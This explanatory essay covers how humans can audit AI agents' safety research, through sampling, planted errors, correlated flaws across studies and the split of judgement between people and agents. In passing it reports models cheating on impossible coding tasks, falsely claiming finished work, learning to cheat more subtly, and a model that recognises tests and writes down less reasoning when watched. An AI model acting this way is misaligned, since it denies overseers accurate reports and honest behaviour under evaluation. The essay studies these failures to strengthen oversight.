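A random sample is the only simple way to learn about the whole of the work, including the parts that nobody suspects. A risk-weighted sample, which concentrates on items with a warning sign, can find more faults. Suppose agents make 10,000 claims, 240 of them wrong, and an automated check flags 2,000 as risky. Suppose also that a reviewer reads 50 claims and catches every fault in them.

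| How she chooses the 50 claims | Chance of finding a fault if the flagged claims include 120 of the wrong ones | Chance if they include only 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 70% | 70% |
| At random from the 2,000 flagged | 95% | 40% |

So a spot check works much better with a good warning sign, though a bad sign is worse than none. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up one line of a company's accounts chose the line with the planted error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. That is a useful advantage, but the errors in this task left clues. An agent's most dangerous errors may be the ones it reports confidently, and those may leave no clues.

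She can combine the two approaches as long as every claim has a known chance of selection. If she reads 40 of the 2,000 flagged claims and ten of the other 8,000, each flagged claim she reads represents 50 claims and each unflagged one represents 800. One wrong claim among the unflagged ten would suggest that about 800 unflagged claims are wrong. That estimate is very rough, but it is a good reason to keep reading. If all ten are right, up to 26% of the unflagged claims could still be wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also recommends choosing some audits at random, either across the whole organisation or within each part of it, so that a company can see whether things are getting better or worse.

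A program can also select what to send to a reviewer. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that uses the AI's confidence in each decision to audit as few as possible while controlling the overall error rate. The method keeps learning from the audits, so it can work even when the confidence scores are misleading. But it treats every audited decision as safe, so a team whose reviewers miss most faults would not get the promised error rate.

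The reviewer has to settle on a method before she sees any results. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) works out guarantees for a related kind of audit and warns that they no longer hold if someone chooses what to audit after inspecting the answers. A reviewer can easily break this rule by accident, for example by reading until the sample looks reassuring and then stopping.

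Safety teams could borrow another rule from financial auditors. Under *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, auditors should examine every item that is too important to leave to chance and sample only from the rest. An item is too important to leave to chance if an error in it could be enough to make the accounts seriously wrong.

In a safety paper, those items are the results that the conclusion depends on. Suppose a paper makes 20 claims, its conclusion needs five of them to be true, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Without any review, all five are right 59% of the time. Now suppose a reviewer has time to check five claims, and she notices and corrects 80% of the faults in them. If she picks the claims at random, the five that matter are all right 66% of the time. If she checks those five, they are all right 90% of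 the time. A reviewer who notices only 30% of faults would reach just 70% by checking the same five, so even checking every key result doesn't guarantee that they are all right.

Checking a sample of a report's claims can't reveal what the agents left out. According to the standard, auditors can't find missing sales by checking the sales a company has recorded, but they could start from the shipping documents instead. Similarly, a reviewer of agents' research can pick some runs from the log of everything the agents ran and check whether the report mentions them. Otherwise, if only one of twelve experiments worked and the report covers only that one, the reviewer could confirm every number without learning about the other eleven.

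An audit also needs a rule for items with missing evidence. If an auditor can't find the documents for an item, PCAOB has the auditor consider whether the conclusion would change if the item were wrong and, if so, look for other evidence. In *AutoAnalysis*, the audit agent disagreed with about five of 30 decisions on whether to include a paper, all because it couldn't open the full text. Those decisions went unchecked, and leaving them out would make the audit look cleaner than it was.

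According to the same standard, an auditor may examine an error and miss it, but good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. The trials with planted errors give little reason to think the risk can be made negligible for research reviewers.

### The result at the top of the leaderboard

Teams usually act on an agent's best result, and a random sample will probably miss it. A reviewer who picks 50 of the August study's 1,601 methods at random has about a 3% chance of including the best one.

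The best result is also more likely to be wrong than an ordinary one, because faults that raise a score help a method win. Suppose 2.4% of methods have such a fault, and the fault always lifts a method above every method without one. With 150 methods on a leaderboard, the winner would be faulty 97% of the time. Real faults rarely help that much, and cheating seldom helped in the August study. But the team still can't judge how far to trust the winner from a fault rate measured across all methods.

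So somebody should read the winner's code and data closely, whatever the random sample shows. That can uncover a leak or a bug, but it can't show whether the method won by luck. To check for luck, the team needs a fresh replication, which means training the model again from new random starting points and testing it on questions that nobody used to choose the winner. Ideally somebody also rewrites the code from the written description, since rerunning the old code would repeat its bugs. This should be feasible in the August study, because a monitor rejected any method whose description left out details needed to reproduce it.

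The team should report the new score instead of the old one, which luck has probably inflated, and judge the method by how far it beats the untrained model. It should also decide in advance how many times to repeat the training, and average the results. Reporting only the best of five runs would again favor a lucky score.

### Can planted errors show how good a reviewer is?

Every bound in this section depends on the reviewer's sensitivity, *s*, which a team can estimate by planting known errors. If the team hides 20 errors in work that a reviewer is about to read and she finds six, her estimated sensitivity is 30%. She shouldn't know which items contain planted errors, and planted errors shouldn't be much more common than real ones, since people catch a larger share of errors when there are more to find.

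Planting 20 errors gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If six are found, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 12% to 54%, so finding no faults in 50 items could put the upper bound on the fault rate anywhere from 11% to 49%. With 100 planted errors and 30 found, the interval is 21% to 40% and the bound is between 15% and 27%. A cautious team would use the higher bound.

A reviewer can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones she missed. If she finds 30% of the planted errors and three real errors in the same material, it probably contained about ten real errors, of which she missed about seven.

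This works only if real errors are as easy to see as planted ones. If she notices 30% of the planted errors but only 10% of the real ones, the three she found suggest a total of 30 real errors, of which 27 remain. Her 50 clean items would then be consistent with a fault rate of up to 58%, rather than up to 19%.

Such a gap is likely because people can plant only the kinds of error they can think of, and they tend to choose ones with a clear right answer so that they can score the test. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught every planted error in the lines it checked. The experiment therefore measured whether the reviewer checked the right lines, but it couldn't measure whether the reviewer would recognise a subtle mistake in them. The DiscoveryAgent team left out the hardest errors, which made the test of its tools fairer but probably gave a worse estimate of how many real errors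 people miss.

Teams can narrow the gap by reusing real errors that were discovered later, through a failed replication or a colleague's complaint. These are more realistic, but they leave out errors that nobody has found. Teams can also have two people review the same work separately. If one finds six real errors, the other finds five, and three are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 6 × 5 / 3, or ten. But if some errors are hard for everyone to see, both reviewers will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

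Meletis and colleagues describe the same problem in animal health. Vets who have never detected an infection have no cases to learn from about how often their surveillance catches it, so they rely on experts' guesses. If those guesses are too high, the data may never correct them, because a missed infection looks the same as no infection.

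## Which decisions should people keep?

A spot check helps only if the reviewer can recognise a fault. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can reliably recognise faults in two of the most important decisions in safety research: choosing what to measure, and combining many results into an overall safety assessment. If they are right, a team could review its agents' work carefully and still release a dangerous model. Having people keep those two decisions is a sensible default for now, but it protects a team less than it seems to, because people can get both wrong without noticing.

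### How can an assessment be wrong if no agent means harm?

Bowkis and colleagues consider a developer whose human researchers and current AI agents study its next model and estimate how likely that model is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the model, which then helps assess its own successor.

Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with errors that nobody notices, so they set aside two other ways this research could go wrong. Agents might sabotage it, or nobody might find a way to make the next model safe, in which case the developer would at least know that it had failed.

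Choosing a measure is hard because researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see what it does. Instead, they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or probes that read a model's internal signals, and then judge how relevant the results are to the behaviour they care about. The flip rate is one such substitute. Combining results is hard because studies can share a weakness that isn't apparent in any one of them. The paper also mentions the related decision of which lines of research deserve more resources.

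Science usually recovers from bad judgement. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The mistake wasted some of their effort. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer may discover the mistake only after releasing the model.

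### Why might AI errors be harder to spot than human ones?

For reviewers, optimisation pressure is probably the most important of the paper's five reasons. Developers train models partly on human approval, so training tends to remove the mistakes that people notice and leave the ones they don't.

Suppose a model makes 100 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 80%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training removes as many of each kind as reviewers would have caught, 20 obvious and 90 subtle mistakes remain. The model now makes 110 mistakes instead of 200, but reviewers catch only 23% of them, down from 45%. The number of mistakes that survive review therefore falls only from 110 to 85.

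Training can also teach a model to hide its mistakes. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a summary of lectures by Christiano (2026). Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. Both models already have successors. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors like these are still fairly easy to catch.

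Agents can also make mistakes that no person would. The paper's example is an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested might see the name. A reviewer may not think to look for such a mistake, although a strange mistake is sometimes easier to notice than a familiar one. Once someone notices this one, fixing it takes seconds.

Agents built on the same model also tend to share mistakes, and they produce more studies than anyone can read closely. The panel of AI judges and the software companies described earlier provide some evidence for both reasons. The remaining reason is that future agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow at all, though this matters less today, when agents mostly refine published methods.

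All five are plausible, but they don't show how large the difference is. A direct test would mix faulty studies by people with faulty studies by agents, hide who wrote each one, and compare how many faults reviewers catch in each group.

Agents' mistakes would do more damage if agents also chose the measures, because a mistake in a measure affects every study that tries to improve the score, not just one experiment and the work that builds on it.

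### What are ten reassuring studies worth?

Bowkis and colleagues describe, without giving numbers, ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous model safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that half of each study's risk comes from one assumption they all share. The assumption has a 5% chance of being false, which would make all ten studies wrong. Each study still has a 10% chance of being wrong, so on average one of the ten is wrong. But the chance that all ten are wrong is now at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher than if their errors were independent. A reviewer who examines the studies one at a time cannot tell these two situations apart.

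The table shows how this affects a safety assessment if the model initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous and a safe model always gets a reassuring result.

| Reassuring studies | Chance that the model is dangerous, if errors are independent | The same, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 40 billion | 1.2% |

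With the shared flaw, the first two studies account for almost all of the reduction in the chance of error. Ten more of the same kind would leave that chance at 1.2%, but one study that didn't depend on the shared assumption, with its own 10% chance of error, would lower it to about 0.12%. A team with spare agents should therefore look for a different kind of evidence before it asks for more studies of the same kind.

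The 5% chance of a shared flaw is also a guess. None of the ten studies measured it, yet the assessment depends mostly on it. If it were 1%, the chance that the model is dangerous after ten studies would be about 0.25%.

Shared flaws of this sort are plausible. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. If a model behaves well because it recognises tests, every study of its behaviour in tests could be wrong for the same reason. Researchers could read the model's written reasoning, but Astra wrote down much less of it when it learned that someone was reading. So these two methods, which look independent, may both depend on the model not knowing that people are watching.

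Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a diagram from safety engineering that shows which claims depend on which others and how strongly. The diagram can include only the connections that somebody has thought of. Comparing studies two at a time won't find them all either, because studies can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent.

A team could simplify the problem by asking an agent to pick the few studies that matter most, but then the team has to trust the agent's choice. The paper also proposes having agents run a handful of new studies that capture what the whole collection found. Another agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions. People would then have much less to check. But if the original studies shared a flaw, new studies that faithfully captured their findings would probably repeat it.

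### Is this a problem with AI, or with research?

Human research has many of the same weaknesses. People who trained in the same field also share assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that an assessment made entirely by people could fail in the same way. So it is useful to compare automated safety research with the research people would otherwise do, which might be too slow to matter. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues for automating safety research mainly because AI may speed up the development of more capable models while safety work is still limited by how much a small number of people can do.

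He also explains why AI work may need closer review than a colleague's. A person can evaluate a string theory textbook by reading it or by asking who wrote and reviewed it, and most judgements combine the two. When a researcher reviews a colleague's code, she usually has good reason to believe that he was trying to get it right, so she only needs to catch honest mistakes. She has less reason to believe that about an agent whose training rewarded it for looking right, so she has to rely more on checking the code itself.

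This difference could shrink. Human researchers also want to impress reviewers, and a team can test an agent on thousands of tasks with known answers, which a human colleague would not agree to.

### How much safety work can a test settle?

A lot of safety work doesn't need such difficult judgements. Carlsmith's doubts are mainly about conceptual work, which people can evaluate only by thinking it over. He is fairly optimistic about automating experimental work, because researchers can keep using the results to correct their ideas, and even more optimistic about work that people can judge by whether a number improves. He also expects companies to work hard on judging AI research in fields such as biology, where they face similar problems, though their solutions might come too late to help with safety.

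Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work differently, into empirical, conceptual and direct work. Empirical work means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. Conceptual work means improving people's understanding of the aim, including how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular system safer, for example by checking its training data. Measuring the flip rate under ten training methods is empirical, deciding whether the flip rate measures sycophancy is conceptual, and removing flattering replies from the next model's training data is direct.

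In practice the same researchers often design a test and run it. Cotton-Barratt still counts the design as conceptual work, because agents could soon automate the rest of the experiment without automating the design. He expects companies to automate empirical safety work anyway, because it needs nearly the same skills as the research that makes models more capable. Good measures then become more valuable, because agents will soon be able to improve almost any score that people ask them to raise.

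He also warns that people might be better at designing training that makes a model safe than at measuring whether it is safe. If so, a team that follows its best measure could end up with a worse model than one that follows its best guess about how to train.

Scores therefore resolve part of the argument. Agents can use them to find out which training method lowers the flip rate most, but not whether the flip rate was worth lowering.

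A related reply is that researchers can tolerate some mistakes. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike says that Anthropic can develop its safeguards step by step along with its models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, since progress between models has been smooth. That seems right for faults that show up early and do limited damage, like most of those in the August study. It is much less reassuring for faults that appear only once a model is powerful enough to do serious harm. The disagreement is largely about how many dangerous faults appear that late.

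### Could agents become better judges than people?

In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Leike says he hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. If that works, insisting on human judgement would make the research worse, just as overruling a chess engine makes the play worse.

People would need a way to know that they had built such a model. Carlsmith suggests starting with problems they can still check. If people can check problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train a model on level one, see how it does on level two, and use the result to predict how it will do on level three. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those people catch the mistakes. Agents that are good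 at experiments could run many such tests, so progress on empirical work might help people judge conceptual work.

Bowkis and colleagues support research like this but doubt that it is enough yet. A model's success at level two predicts its success at level three only if the levels differ in nothing but difficulty. A model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests will reproduce any flaw in those tests. Another approach breaks a hard judgement into easier ones for people to check, but somebody then has to combine the answers, and existing methods don't deal well with answers that share a flaw.

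David Demitri Africa, writing about a research strategy for alignment, thinks AI can suggest ways to turn a vague concern into a precise definition but can't yet judge whether the definition captures the concern. He expected this limit to last at least 18 months. This is one researcher's forecast in a fast-changing field, so teams should keep testing it.

### "People keep the measure and the conclusion"

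A natural compromise is for people to choose the measure and draw the safety conclusion, and for agents to do everything in between.

The rule mainly stops agents from choosing an easier goal. If a team asks agents to make a model less sycophantic and lets them define sycophancy, the agents might count explicit compliments, which training can easily remove while the model keeps agreeing with false beliefs. They may do this without trying to cheat, because a measure that responds quickly to training can look like a good one. If people choose the measure, its flaws are also less likely to match the flaws in the agents' own work. When the team decides whether to release a model, at least one person has to be able to explain the decision.

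But a person can choose a bad measure too, and agents will then improve the score on it faster than a human team could. She may also control less of the measure than she thinks. If she chooses the flip rate but an agent decides which replies count as flips, the agent has partly defined the measure.

Keeping the conclusion is even harder, because people have to do more than read and approve the agents' summary. *Automation collapse*, an essay on checking automated safety research, considers a team that accepts a training method invented by agents because the trained models pass the team's tests. The team then needs a good argument that the tests would have caught a bad method. The essay concludes that people have to write that argument themselves and scrutinize it as much as if they had invented the method. Otherwise, they have to check the agents' own reasoning about why the method is safe,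 which is even more demanding.

The rule fails completely if she can't tell a good measure or conclusion from a bad one. A team could partly test this by giving her ten older sycophancy tests and asking which ones predicted how models behaved in real conversations. Later research would need to have settled the answers, and she would need not to know them. If she gets five right, she is doing no better than guessing. She would also have about a one in 18 chance of getting at least eight right by guessing, so the team would need more than ten examples to be confident in her.

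If she does badly, she can make a narrower claim rather than hand the decision to an untested agent, which wouldn't solve the problem. "The model gave up 15% of its correct answers on this quiz" may be easy to support when "the model is honest" isn't. A narrow claim is less useful for deciding on a release, but it doesn't give decision-makers false confidence.

### Forty hours for the sycophancy study

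The plan below gives people 40 hours for the whole study and puts most of that time where a test is least likely to expose a mistake. The figures are illustrative.

| Step | Who does it | Human hours | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Both | 4 | Agents can list options and earlier work, but no score shows which question matters |
| Choosing the measure | Person | 9 | A mistake here affects every later result |
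| Designing the experiment | Both | 4 | Agents can propose many designs, and she can reject those that answer a different question |
| Coding | Agent | 3 | She can test the script on replies that people have graded |
| Running | Agent | 0 | Software can flag failed calls and cut-off replies |
| Analysing | Both | 8 | Agents can do the calculations, but the replies may show something the flip rate misses |
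| Writing up | Both | 4 | Agents can draft quickly, but she has to check which runs they left out |
| Drawing a safety conclusion | Person | 8 | No test can settle it, and it could affect a decision to release a model |

This plan gives three hours to coding and running, and 17 to the measure and the conclusion. If she gave each step five hours, each pair would get ten.

Of the nine hours for the measure, the researcher spends three grading 60 replies by hand, at three minutes each. A colleague uses another three to grade the same replies separately. If they disagree about 12 of the 60, their definition of a flip is unclear. A script would hide that problem because it would grade every reply anyway.

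She spends the last three hours designing a second measure that doesn't share the quiz's weaknesses. For example, it could use longer conversations in which the imaginary user mentions a false belief in passing while asking about something else. If a training method improves scores on both measures, the improvement is less likely to be due to a quirk of the quiz.

The graded replies also make the code easy to check. The agent never sees the grades while it writes the script. If the Sydney bug affects 5% of replies, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 graded replies will expose it, as long as she looks at every case where the script disagrees with the human grades.

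During the analysis, she reads about 80 replies, including some that the script didn't count as flips, before she opens the agent's summary. She might find that the model often keeps its answer but apologises so much that a user would think it had changed it.

The researcher writes the safety conclusion herself before she asks an agent to attack it. She lists what each piece of evidence assumes, and counts pieces that share an assumption as closer to one piece than to several. If all her evidence comes from quizzes and invented conversations, she can't say much about what happens when a patient names the wrong dose. She can state that limit in her conclusion, or ask for a medical version of the test with questions that a pharmacist has checked.

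She should revise the plan when new evidence warrants it. For example, if agents repeatedly chose better designs than she did in blind comparisons, she could spend those four hours on other work.

### The same forty hours without a score

A team might ask what a low flip rate today can show about a much stronger future model that recognises tests. The answer will eventually become clear, but the team needs it before that model exists. This makes the question conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, even though it is about how a model will behave.

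There is no script to check and no score to improve, so the plan looks quite different.

| Step | Who does it | Human hours | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the question, and what would change her mind | Person | 5 | A vague question lets almost any answer look good |
| Writing a first answer | Person and a colleague, separately | 10 | Their views stay independent of the agents' and of each other's |
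| Finding arguments and objections | Agent | 5 | Agents can search widely, and people need the hours only to read |
| Testing the parts that are testable | Both | 4 | Agents can run the experiments once people agree on what the results would mean |
| Checking the main argument step by step | Both | 10 | Agents can attack each step, but people have to decide whether the attack succeeds |
| Drawing a conclusion | Person and the colleague | 6 | They have to decide how much doubt remains |

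People now write their own answer before reading the agents', because a fluent argument is hard to forget and because they can notice what the agents left out only if they have thought about the question themselves. This would waste time if the agents' answer were easy to test. People also ask the agents for a few strong arguments instead of a hundred, because a hundred essays by the same model may rest on the same assumption, and nobody could check them all in ten hours.

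Agents could still test part of the question by checking whether today's models flip less often when they recognise the quiz. If they do, a low flip rate is weaker evidence about any model that recognises tests. If they don't, the worry is smaller for today's models, but somebody still has to judge whether a much stronger model would behave the same way.

To test their checking, the two researchers can ask another colleague to hide a subtle mistake in one of the arguments. If they both miss it, they should be less confident in the arguments that seemed sound.

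The researchers may still disagree after 40 hours. Carlsmith notes that philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they can't agree on the answer, so the time needn't be wasted. If they do disagree, the researchers should record both answers and the step where their reasoning diverges, rather than ask an agent to decide between them or average their views into one confident number. The overall safety assessment should still hold up if the more worrying answer is true.
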